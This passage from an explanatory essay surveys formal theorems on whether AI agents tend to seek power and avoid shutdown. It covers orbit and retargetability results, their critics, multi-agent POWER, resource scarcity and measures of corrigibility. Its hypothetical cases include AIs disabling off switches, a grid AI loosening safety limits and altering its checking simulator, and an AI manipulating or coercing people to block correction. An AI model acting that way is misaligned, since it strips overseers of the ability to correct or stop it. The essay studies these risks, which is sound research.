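Nobody will draw an AI's goal from a uniform distribution, so a result about random rewards would be of limited use. Turner and colleagues prove a result that holds for any starting goal. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. In the example, if shutdown is worth 0.9 and the other outcomes are worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, shutting down is optimal. These four rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18.

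An inequality holds "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many reward functions as its reverse is. This guarantees only that it holds for at least half of each orbit's members, leaving out ties, although the share can be much larger, as it is here.

Suppose the futures open to the agent after action a contain a copy of those open after action b, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns every pattern of future visits available after b into one available after a. The proof pairs each goal for which b is better with a goal for which a is better, by swapping the rewards of the same states. Different goals have different partners, so the goals that favour b cannot outnumber those that favour a. If a also offers some future worth choosing that has no counterpart after b, the goals that favour a can outnumber the rest. Under some conditions on which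 states the agent can reach, the same reasoning shows that a tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal.

Exact copies are rare in complicated environments. But the conditions are much easier to meet for agents that maximise long-run average reward, because only the states where they can settle matter. Such agents tend not to settle in one particular state when they could settle in others. An agent that enters shutdown has settled there, because shutdown is a terminal state, so these agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, ignoring the game's usual score. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost.

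The result is only about where agents end up. It implies that a robot in a room will tend not to stay forever on one given spot in the middle of the floor, but not that it will avoid walking across that spot.

### An action can bring more POWER and be optimal less often

Optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample, which also appears in Turner's doctoral thesis. In it, an agent that goes north can reach three lasting outcomes, and one that goes north-east can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards and a γ of 1, north leads to POWER 3/4 and north-east to POWER 2/3. Yet north is optimal for only a third of goals and north-east for two thirds, because north is a detour unless the best outcome is the one that north-east can't reach.

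"Power is useful for most goals" and "most goals favour the action that brings the most power" are separate claims. They coincide when an agent chooses between two actions whose lasting outcomes don't overlap, and one action's set of outcomes contains a copy of the other's. The choice between shutting down and staying on is usually of this kind, since an agent that has been switched off for good can't reach any other outcome. The choice to acquire money or computers often isn't of this kind. An agent may have a more direct route to what it wants, and the theorems then don't settle whether it will go out of its way to get more.

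### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems are not optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't need optimality. It needs only a decision process with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, that can be changed to redirect the outcome. The process is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some reshuffling of the setting turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such reshufflings for every setting, and they never produce the same setting twice, then each orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A.

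In a simplified Pac-Man, the agent can die, end up with a cherry or end up with an apple. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, an agent that maximises utility dies. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the agent go for the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes it go for the apple, so at least twice as many assignments of utilities favour survival as favour death. The theorem also covers a process that ignores rewards and picks one of the three outcomes at random. That process survives two times in three, but it would be odd to say that it wants to live. "Tends to seek power" therefore describes results here and implies nothing about motives.

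It makes a large difference whether the setting redirects a process's actions or its final outcomes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is "down". A process that can redirect its choice of action will choose one of the other four at least four times as often as it chooses "down". If every action except "down" were fatal, such a process would tend to die. A process that can redirect the final outcome would tend to go down the ladder and live, because far more outcomes are available to a living player. Turner and Tadepalli think the second kind is both more worrying and more useful. They also speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the game's first room under any rewards of the kind they consider, so nobody could redirect it to the treasure beyond. More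 recent algorithms explore the whole level. On this view, past AI systems were safe because they lacked the skill to seek power, and developers are trying to make AI systems more skilled.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár study how training affects power-seeking in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume the agent has learned one of them. Many goals remain possible because those rewards don't determine what the agent values in situations it never met. Krakovna and Kramár then place the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove that, under simplifying assumptions, it is likely to avoid shutdown. This set of goals is closer to practice than an orbit that contains every shuffled version of a goal, but the result still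 depends on how training selects among goals that fit the data equally well.

These models contain one agent and an environment, so they include no human whose power could fall. Any people present are part of how the environment behaves. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they call this an extrapolation and say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking POWER disempowers others. Mathematically, it doesn't always do so. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will each go along with whatever anyone else suggests, so every one of them has complete power over the toppings. People start to compete for power once they want different things and stop deferring to each other.

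### Do the theorems predict what an AI would do?

Thorstad separates three claims, which he calls *goal realization*, *goal pursuit* and *catastrophic goal pursuit*. The third is that AIs will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish this claim, and he raises three objections.

One objection is that the theorems concern shutdown, and avoiding shutdown matters most for an AI that already wants to disempower people. It explains why they couldn't simply turn the AI off, but not why the AI would want to disempower them. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, and the theorems don't rule out that those goals are to help humanity or save the whales. The objection is right that the theorems don't show why an AI would cause a catastrophe. It weakens the case for corrigibility less, because an AI that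 disables its off switch to save the whales has still taken away the means of correcting it.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems depend on how states are counted. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the worked example, replacing shutdown with nine dream states cuts the probability that one of the original three outcomes is best from 3/4 to 3/12. Thorstad argues that either designers have an easy solution or a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same. He has some sympathy for the second view, but anyone who holds it can no longer infer that an agent will resist shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.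 The objection seems logically sound to me, because the number of states in a model doesn't determine whether an AI's goals distinguish among them.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about an agent's actual goal by shuffling the values it assigns to outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling these values produces someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad is lucky not to be that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffled versions that favour crime, without making him any more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, an AI trained on reasonably good data might reliably learn to prefer being switched off to harming people, however many harmful outcomes there are.

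Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They point out that counting every member of an orbit equally is a choice, that designers try to specify good rewards, and that some members are more likely than others. They answer that it may be hard to find a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorems therefore describe what to expect when we know almost nothing about an AI's goal, and evidence about training should change that expectation.

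The disagreement then moves to what training achieves. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. He takes such answers as a sign that language models are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal than the machines in older thought experiments. Turner (2022) had argued in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that a capable AI may know what people want and still not do it. A single chat reply is good evidence that a model knows what people want, but rather weak evidence of how it will act.

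### Weak tendencies and choices that power can't rank

In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked which choices an agent with random desires would tend to favour. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires and having more choices later. He didn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources, and he concluded that the biases support predictions of catastrophe only weakly. Thorstad reports that Gallow also doubts that disempowering humans would keep an agent's options open, because some options would disappear if there were fewer other agents to deal with.

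Gallow also worries that "power" can be defined so broadly that its usefulness becomes a tautology. Tarsney replies with definitions and proofs. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, maximises the expected utility of the final outcome, and has a random utility function that is not biased in advance towards any outcome. At each point the agent can bring about a range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and some others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the branch extends the range in every direction, a random agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to reach it. Survival, free information and all-purpose resources roughly fit these descriptions, so the results, though simple, are not empty.

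But real choices usually close some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what a random agent will probably do. His proof compares two kinds of control over ten outcomes. In the first branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 11/12 from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which branch offers more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which are assumed to be unknown. POWER avoids the problem by fixing a distribution of goals at the start, so the accuracy of its predictions depends on how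 accurate that distribution is.

Tarsney makes one important exception, for the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. This ability is attractive to nearly every agent of this kind, unless the agent is already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The argument for power-seeking is therefore strongest for an AI with a good chance of near-total control. It predicts much less about an AI among many rivals, for which bidding for power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

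On the weakness of the tendency, Tarsney remarks that even odds of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be quite enough to worry about. He would most like to know how the odds change when power is costly or hard to get, and the worked example gives a rough idea. Suppose that staying on costs the agent c at every step, perhaps because it has to keep guarding its off switch. The probability that staying on is optimal becomes

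3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

At c = 0.25, this is almost exactly one half. With 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the probability is 99% at c = 0 and about 74% at c = 0.25. An agent with more to gain will accept a larger c, but no number of extra outcomes raises the probability above 1 − c. In this example, then, a high c makes resistance unlikely however much the agent stands to gain.

### Turner's later doubts

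Turner has come to agree with some of the criticism. When the first theorems were still new, a critic argued in a forum exchange that thinking about optimal policies at all was a mistake. The critic said that in any realistic setting, an optimal policy is absurdly complex, would take infinite computing power to find, and is more like a giant cheat sheet than a skill. Turner answered that physicists start with simplified models, such as spherical cows, and add the details later. Years later, Turner added a note saying that the critic had been right and that failing to listen had made the work much less useful.

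The other doubt, which Turner also raised about the catastrophic convergence conjecture (CCC), is that reward shapes a network in training without necessarily becoming its goal. Turner now thinks the first paper is badly mistaken in treating reward as the agent's goal, and the sequel less so. In a footnote to the sequel, Turner and Tadepalli warn that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all. They speculate that different rewards would still instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, designers could still redirect a trained agent through its reward, and the theorem would apply. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with goals of their own. How many trained systems are like that is an empirical question.

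Turner's forecasts changed too, although the theorems stayed the same. In the 2022 thesis, Turner estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years if the field stayed on its course. By September 2024, Turner was much less pessimistic about the technical problem.

### Catastrophe without power-seeking

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a catastrophic result by another route. It considers a designer who can't write down everything she wants, so she gives an AI an approximate objective. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning that it scores outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. The AI knows its environment thoroughly and picks the policy that scores best.

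They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a randomly chosen policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen *objective* rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. They call the value of the best ignorant policy the contemporary value, and the value of optimising the best ignorant objective the primordial value, written V̄. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. To stay above the threshold, the approximate objective must contain at least

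(1/p) × d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and σ̄ measures the spread of results around V̄. The function d (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different two biased coins are, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. Roughly, d grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because it takes more information to point to one. The factor 1/p arises because most outcomes that the designer could point to will turn out to be unattainable, so she needs a long list of alternatives.

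How alarming this is depends on the values in the bound. With V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001 and p at one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less data than developers routinely use. Marklund and colleagues believe realistic cases are much worse. For an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid, they suggest describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Those figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

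The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the AI can't learn anything about one outcome's reward from another's. A second version lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. People's values are surely more regular than that. A version of Thorstad's objection to shuffled goals also applies here, because both sets of theorems rely heavily on treating the value of each outcome as unrelated to the rest.

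The proof doesn't rely on power-seeking or assume anything about survival, resources or keeping options open. Marklund and colleagues mention power-seeking only when they review earlier work. In their grid example, the AI is scored on the number of outages. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that would have caught the problem. The AI doesn't have to want control of anything beyond the software it already runs. If the theorem describes real systems, removing the incentive to seek power would not be enough to make them safe, which is the gap Collman saw in the wording of the CCC.

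That doesn't refute the conjecture, however. The theorem assumes an AI that can already bring about extreme outcomes, while a real system might first have to acquire that power. It also defines catastrophe more narrowly, as a bad result under the designer's one true reward function, whereas the CCC is about people losing the ability to achieve many different goals.

Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to limit the AI's capability. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a poor objective can beat the contemporary value if the AI doesn't optimise it too hard. The other is to keep updating the objective as the designer sees what the AI does. The theorem covers only objectives fixed in advance, so it wouldn't apply to such a system. But this second remedy works only if the AI accepts the updates, and a maximiser of a fixed objective has a reason to resist them, as Soares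 and colleagues described.

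## Theorems on whether one agent's gain is another's loss

Link 2 of the argument, that an AI's gain in power is a human loss, needs a model with at least two agents and a definition of power for an agent whose results depend on what the others do. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) is the main attempt to provide one. Jacob Stavrianos (midco) did the research, and Alex Turner (TurnTrout) supervised it. The paper's theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. If everyone in such a game plays as well as possible, the players divide a fixed amount of power between them. In other games, an AI and the humans around it can gain power together.

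### Power in a game with other players

Stavrianos and Turner start with the example of a team project. A worker has a goal for the finished product, but her teammates' work affects it too. She does best if they carry out all her wishes and worst if they sabotage her. More often, they have their own goals, which partly agree with hers. Her power therefore depends on what they will do.

A Bayesian game models this kind of situation and allows the players to be unsure what the others want. It runs as follows:

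1. Chance gives each player i a type, tᵢ, which fixes that player's goal. Everyone knows the probabilities, but each player sees only their own type.
2. All the players choose their actions at the same time.
3. Player i receives the payoff rᵢ(tᵢ, a), where a is the list of everyone's actions.

A strategy gives the action a player takes for each type, or the probability of each action. Write σ for the full list of strategies and σ₋ᵢ for everyone's strategy except player i's. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the payoff that player i expects from the action aᵢ, given type tᵢ, when the others follow σ₋ᵢ. The definition is then

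POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)],

where the maximum is over player i's actions and the average E is over player i's types. To calculate it, hold everyone else's strategies fixed, find the best reply for each goal the player might have, and average the results. The other players' strategies take the place that the state had in the single-agent formula. The discount rate disappears because the game ends after one move.

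In the comments on the essay, Turner described an earlier idea, which was to measure what a player could achieve if everyone else did their best to stop them. Turner said this "wasn't quite right". Under that measure, the worker's power would depend on sabotage that none of her teammates intends. The 2021 definition instead measures what a player could achieve given how the others actually behave.

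### The constant-sum theorem

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, c. Chess is an example with c = 0 if a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and a draw counts as a win for Black. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies in which no player, whatever their type, could expect to do better by switching to another action. midco and TurnTrout proved that in a constant-sum game the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if they are playing a Nash equilibrium.

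The proof takes five steps:

1. Take one player with one type. The payoff from her best action is at least as high as the average payoff from the actions she really takes, because a maximum is never below an average. The two are equal only if every action she might take is a best reply.
2. Average over her types. Her POWER is therefore at least as high as Uᵢ(σ), the payoff she actually expects.
3. Add this up over all the players. The sum of their POWERs is at least the sum of their expected payoffs.
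4. In every outcome the payoffs add up to c, so the expected payoffs add up to c as well. The sum of the POWERs is therefore at least c.
5. The sum equals c only if step 1 holds with equality for every player and every type that can occur. Then everyone is making a best reply, which is what a Nash equilibrium is.

The excess over c is the total that the players lose through their own mistakes. The sum counts each loss twice, once in the POWER of the player who made the mistake, because she could still avoid it, and once in her opponents' POWER, because they can profit from it. In a chess game between two beginners, each has the power to win, because perfect play would easily beat the other. The sum counts both possibilities, although the players can't both win.

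### Matching pennies

Suppose an AI and a human each show heads or tails. The AI receives +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, and the human receives the opposite. The AI shows heads with probability p, and the human shows heads with probability q. The AI's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 if it shows heads and 1 − 2q if it shows tails. Its POWER is the larger of these, |2q − 1|. By the same reasoning, the human's POWER is |2p − 1|.

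| How they play | AI's POWER | Human's POWER | Sum | Human's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| AI tosses its coin, human always shows heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss their coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is an equilibrium. Both players lose all their power between the first row and the last, even though the game is constant-sum. A fixed total of payoffs therefore doesn't guarantee that one player's gain in power is another's loss.

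The formulas also show that a player's POWER depends only on how the *other* player behaves. Stavrianos made the same point in general terms, writing that improving your own play doesn't raise your POWER but tends to reduce your opponents'. So an AI that plays the same game better can lower human POWER without gaining any itself, and it can raise its own POWER by its own efforts only if it changes the game.

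Suppose the players are at the coin-tossing equilibrium and the AI installs a hidden camera that shows it the human's coin before it chooses, so it can match every time. At the new equilibrium, the AI's POWER has risen from 0 to 1 and the human's has fallen from 0 to −1. The AI's gain equals the human's loss, as it must when the players are at equilibrium both before and after the change and the total stays the same. If both players had instead been showing heads every time before the camera was installed, the human's POWER would have fallen by 2 and the AI's would not have risen.

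The last column of the table shows a further difficulty with the multi-agent definition. Like the single-agent formula, it counts the best possible choice, even one the player would never find. In the first row the human loses every round, yet her POWER is 1 because she could win every round by switching to tails. Human attainable utility (AU) uses the plans that people would actually follow, so if she always shows heads out of habit, her AU is −1. When the AI starts tossing its coin, her POWER falls from 1 to 0 while her AU *rises* from −1 to 0.

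A small change makes the theorem fit fallible humans better. Suppose the AI always makes the best reply to what people actually do. Its POWER is then its expected payoff, and people's AU for the opposing goal is their expected payoff, so the two add up to exactly c. Every gain in the AI's POWER is therefore an equal loss of human AU, however badly the humans play. This version still requires the human's goal to be the exact opposite of the AI's.

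With more than two players, even if gains and losses of power balance exactly, one player's gain doesn't determine which other players lose. At equilibrium, an AI may take power from a rival AI and leave humans' power unchanged. Equilibria are also harder to compare. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's POWER is the same at every equilibrium, but *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) points out that games with more players have no comparably simple value.

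### Constant-sum games and the range of human goals

The constant-sum condition is strict because the payoffs must add up to c for every combination of types. If the AI has one fixed goal and the human might have any of a hundred, her payoff under each of the hundred must equal c minus the AI's payoff in every outcome. All her possible goals are then the same goal, which is to oppose the AI. Under the theorem, her goals can differ only if the AI's goal changes with hers, so that it opposes whichever one she has.

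An AI that wants paperclips is very different. It doesn't care whether people prefer novels or pianos, and if an earthquake destroys its factory and their houses, both the AI and the people lose. So the theorem doesn't directly support the claim that humans lose "whatever their goals", which is link 3 of the argument. It describes what Stavrianos and Turner call maximal misalignment, and its conclusion might hold approximately in milder cases.

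The forum commenter adamShimi objected that the result was "pretty obvious", since better play by one player in a constant-sum game leaves the others less able to get what they want. Turner replied that the definition had taken a long time to find and that the theorem had been a surprise. Turner had expected POWER to add up to the constant however people played, and at first didn't believe Stavrianos. Turner added that the work was meant to prove something people already found plausible, using the same notion of power as the single-agent theorems. After rereading the proof, adamShimi acknowledged missing where the extra power comes from and became somewhat more enthusiastic, but still thought that one theorem was little support for the framework. The proof is short, and most of its value lies in step 5, which shows that the exact trade-off fails whenever somebody makes mistakes.

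Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, disliked the consequence that total power is greatest when everybody plays badly. He suggested measuring "useful power" as each player's share of the total, so that a general decline in skill wouldn't count as a general gain in power. Turner answered that this would make a varying quantity look constant and that the ordinary intuition about power is wrong here, and the exchange ended there. For the question of what humans can achieve, Kokotajlo's worry seems more important, because people can't use opportunities they don't notice. Calculating AU from people's actual plans addresses this worry without dividing by the total.

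### Shared payoffs and trade

Stavrianos and Turner proposed a more general principle, *power-scarcity*: in games with several agents, players tend to gain POWER at another player's expense. A commenter called Pattern asked whether this holds when the game isn't constant-sum. Stavrianos replied that they had proved it only for constant-sum games and conjectured it for others. Pattern suspected that life differs from games because new ideas can add options that nobody had before.

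A small change to the payoffs in matching pennies lets both players gain POWER by moving from one equilibrium to another. Suppose both receive +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. The formulas for POWER are still |2q − 1| and |2p − 1|. If both players toss their coins, they are at an equilibrium where each has a POWER of 0. If both always show heads, they are now at an equilibrium too, because neither wants to switch, and each has a POWER of 1.

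Stavrianos and Turner suspected that when players share the same payoffs, their POWERs add up to the highest total possible. The coin-tossing equilibrium is a counterexample to that claim as worded, because players with identical interests still have to coordinate.

Most real cases lie between these two games. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that every two-player game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a zero-sum game and a game in which both players receive the same payoff. For an outcome with payoffs A and B, the zero-sum part gives the players (A − B)/2 and (B − A)/2, and the shared part gives each of them (A + B)/2.

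Their example has two hot-dog vendors. Each day a vendor takes a cart to the beach, where there are 200 customers, or to the airport, where there are 80. If both pick the same place, they split the customers equally. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the $1 vendor went to the airport instead, the two would earn $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total.

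With a binding agreement and side payments, they can divide that gain. In the zero-sum part of the game, both vendors do best at the beach, where the $3 vendor gets $100 and the other gets −$100. The best outcome in the shared part gives them $340 each. Adding the two parts gives the $3 vendor $440 and the other $240. To reach these totals, the $3 vendor sells alone at the beach and pays the other $160 to stay away. Each is $140 better off than without the agreement.

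The baseline in that comparison is a world in which both vendors are already trading. Suppose instead that one vendor is a human, the other is an AI, and the baseline is a world without the AI, in which the human would be the only vendor on the beach.

| Human vendor | No AI | AI, no agreement | AI, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes $3 per customer (AI makes $1) | $600 | $300 | $440 |
| Makes $1 per customer (AI makes $3) | $200 | $100 | $240 |

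The more productive human loses $160 even under the agreement. The less productive human gains $40, because the AI makes enough at the beach to pay her more than she used to earn there. Trade can therefore turn an AI's gain into a human gain, even compared with a world without the AI, but it doesn't always.

The human also gets her $240 only because she could take her cart to the beach if the AI refused to pay. If the AI could keep her away by force, she would earn $80 at the airport and the AI would save $160 a day. So an AI that trades peacefully while people can still get in its way may have a reason to take that ability from them. Kalai and Kalai list the need for binding agreements as the first limit on where their solution applies, and it is far from clear who would enforce such an agreement against an AI much more powerful than its partners.

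An extra strategy can even lower a player's payoff when the players can't make agreements, as Kalai and Kalai mention. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Turner's example, one driver tears off the steering wheel and wins, despite having fewer options, because the other now has to swerve. The 2021 definition has everyone move at once and deliberately leaves out this kind of advantage. An AI that could commit itself before people did might gain a great deal without acquiring anything.

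### Degrees of alignment between players

If constant-sum games are one extreme and shared payoffs the other, a measure of where a game lies between them might predict how scarce power is in it. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up to the constant-sum theorem, looks for such a measure. It starts from three totals, each at least as large as the one before: the players' actual combined payoff, the largest combined payoff they could get, and the sum of what each would get in their own favourite outcome.

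For the vendors without an agreement these are $400, $680 and $800. The first gap, $280, comes from poor coordination. The second, $120, comes from a conflict of interests, since they can't both have the beach to themselves. The proposed measure, α, is minus the second gap:

α = (largest combined payoff) − (sum of the players' individual best payoffs).

It is −120 for the vendors, −2 for matching pennies and 0 for the version in which both players want a match.

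The measure has weaknesses. A very unlikely outcome that greatly benefits one player, such as winning the lottery, can change α drastically. So can the choice of units, since counting the vendors' money in cents multiplies it by 100. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which studies agents that act on behalf of others, lists properties that a good measure should have. One is that a measure of collective alignment should stay the same under any change to the payoffs that preserves the players' collective preferences.

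The economists Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022) use the division into two games in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, scoring a game by its distance from its zero-sum part and from its common-interest part. In experiments on well-known types of game, people cooperate more and compete less when the index is lower. This is evidence that the division captures something about how people play, though it doesn't measure anybody's power.

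The follow-up essay ends with the question "how the heck does this all connect back to POWER-scarcity?" and leaves it unanswered. The vendor example suggests one reason an answer might not settle link 2 anyway. α is a single number for the whole game, so it doesn't show which player loses. It is −120 whichever vendor is the human, yet with an agreement the human loses $160 in one case and gains $40 in the other.

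### When accumulation leaves humans with less

In arguments about AI, power often means resources such as land, energy or computers. Suppose there are 100 units of something that nobody has claimed yet, and that humans gain 1 in payoff for every unit they use, up to the most they can use within the time horizon (the figures are constructed). If that limit is h and an AI takes x units, the humans lose

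max(0, h + x − 100).

| AI takes | Loss if humans can use 10 | Loss if they can use 30 | Loss if they can use 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| 95 | 5 | 25 | 85 |

If humans can use 30 of 100 units, they lose nothing when an AI takes 60, even though the AI then has more than they could use. If it takes 80, they lose 10. With a horizon long enough for humans to use 90, they lose 50 units to the first AI and 70 to the second. In the forum discussion, Turner described the underlying intuition that one person's gain means other people's loss "after 'some point'". Here that point is 100 − h units, where h is the number humans can use, so it changes with the horizon. If humans can use 30 units now and twice as many every ten years, an AI that takes 60 makes them lose nothing today, 20 units in ten years and 60 in twenty.

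An early share matters more when resources grow. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* outlines a 2016 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which an agent spreads its resources over separate regions, and its choices at one step determine what new resources it has at the next. If holdings grow like that, an AI that takes a unit today also takes whatever humans would have grown from it. Christian Tarsney cautions that results relying on such specific assumptions about the environment give only limited support to the general case for power-seeking. The same caution applies to the 100 units. Some valuable things aren't scarce in this way, since an AI that learns how to make a vaccine doesn't use up the knowledge.

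The columns of the table can also stand for different human goals. Someone who wants to learn the piano may need 10 units, while someone who wants to settle another planet may need 90. An AI that takes 60 harms only the second person. As it takes more, it also harms people whose goals need less, but it must take everything before it harms every goal that needs resources. So "whatever their goals" needs qualifying, because the number of goals that suffer depends on how much the AI takes.

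All of this holds if the AI's use of its units does little for humans, even if the AI doesn't want the opposite of what they want. Stavrianos hoped that a general theory of power-scarcity would show that an AI with goals roughly unrelated to human goals has an incentive to compete with people for POWER. The resource example supports this if the AI's demand for resources is large enough. An AI that needs only 60 units has no reason to compete with people who need 30, but an AI that can always use another unit will run into any limit on the supply. Ogre has a reason to dethrone Giant under similar conditions.

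Sharing can cancel the loss. Suppose that humans could use 90 units and the AI takes 80, so they have 20 left. If the AI multiplies its units by a factor g and hands back a fraction s of the result, humans lose nothing as long as

20 + 80gs ≥ 90.

To compensate people, an AI that doesn't increase its holdings would have to return 87.5% of them, while one that increases them tenfold could return less than 9% of the larger total. A very productive AI could therefore compensate people with a small share of what it holds. This is the best reason to doubt that its gain has to be their loss. But people would depend on the AI to keep compensating them. If it stopped, they would be left with 20 units and might be unable to get the rest back.

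A more recent theorem makes no assumption about totals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI assistant that serves one person, the user, in a space shared with another, the bystander. It measures each person's influence by *empowerment*, which is how much information a person's actions carry about the situation some steps later. If someone is equally likely to choose each of four actions, and each leads to a different situation, her empowerment is 2 bits. If an assistant's behaviour makes all four lead to the same situation, it is zero. Empowerment differs from POWER and AU because it ignores goals, but it also falls when a person's choices stop making a difference.

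Yang and colleagues compare the assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Suppose that the assistant takes such actions η more times than the reference would, with later times counting for less, and that the bystander's gains from everything else it does come to at most ε. The bystander is worse off overall if

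ηδ > ε.

For example, five extra trade-offs that each take 0.2 from the bystander outweigh gains of 0.6 elsewhere. The proof does little more than add up losses and gains, and it assumes that the bystander doesn't adapt to the assistant. But the result replaces the requirement for perfectly opposed goals with a question about how often an assistant chooses actions that help one person and harm another. One example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, leaving the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. The harm is unintended, because the assistant's objective doesn't include the team's needs.

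Yang and colleagues note that some actions help both people or harm neither. How common each kind is depends on the environment and the assistant's goal. No theorem determines this in advance, but researchers can measure whether human and AI power rise together or move in opposite directions in a small simulated world.

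## Formal definitions of human influence over an AI

According to link 4 of the argument, a corrigible AI avoids the loss of human attainable utility (AU). Testing this in theory requires a precise account of how humans keep influence over an AI. Alex Turner counted the ways a human can change the AI's policy. Carey and Everitt worked out when an off switch protects the person who holds it. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to define a goal that would make an AI corrigible if it pursued nothing else. Under each account, an AI that people can influence could still leave some of them worse off.

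### Counting the policies a human can install

Turner's measure, which dates from 2020, applies to a game between a human and an AI in which actions can change the players' policies as well as the world. Typing at a terminal might replace the AI's program, for instance. A fixed rule of the environment determines such effects, and neither player controls it. The measure, policy-modification corrigibility, is

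C = max I(π_H now; π_AI at time n),

where π_H is the human's policy, π_AI is the AI's policy and n is some later time. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one of the two policies reveals about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the plans that the human could think of.

If chance plays no part, C is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different policies the human could leave the AI with by time n. A human has 3 bits of influence if she can install any of eight policies, and none if the AI ends up with the same policy whatever she does. A cleverer human may have more influence over the same AI because she can think of more plans.

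Turner modelled C on empowerment, which measures influence over the situation in general, but C measures only influence over the AI's policy. For example, if an AI always copies the human, jumping left when she jumps left, her actions affect what it does but never change its policy, so C is zero.

In Turner's example, the human and the AI decide the colour of a room whose walls start out blue. The human can make a weak or a determined attempt to paint the walls, or go to a terminal and enter any policy for the AI. The AI can do nothing, switch the terminal on or off, or promote a colour by persuasion, manipulation or force. Persuasion defeats her weak attempt but not her determined one. Whatever she does, manipulation has an x% chance of setting the colour and cancelling any correction, and force is certain to do both.

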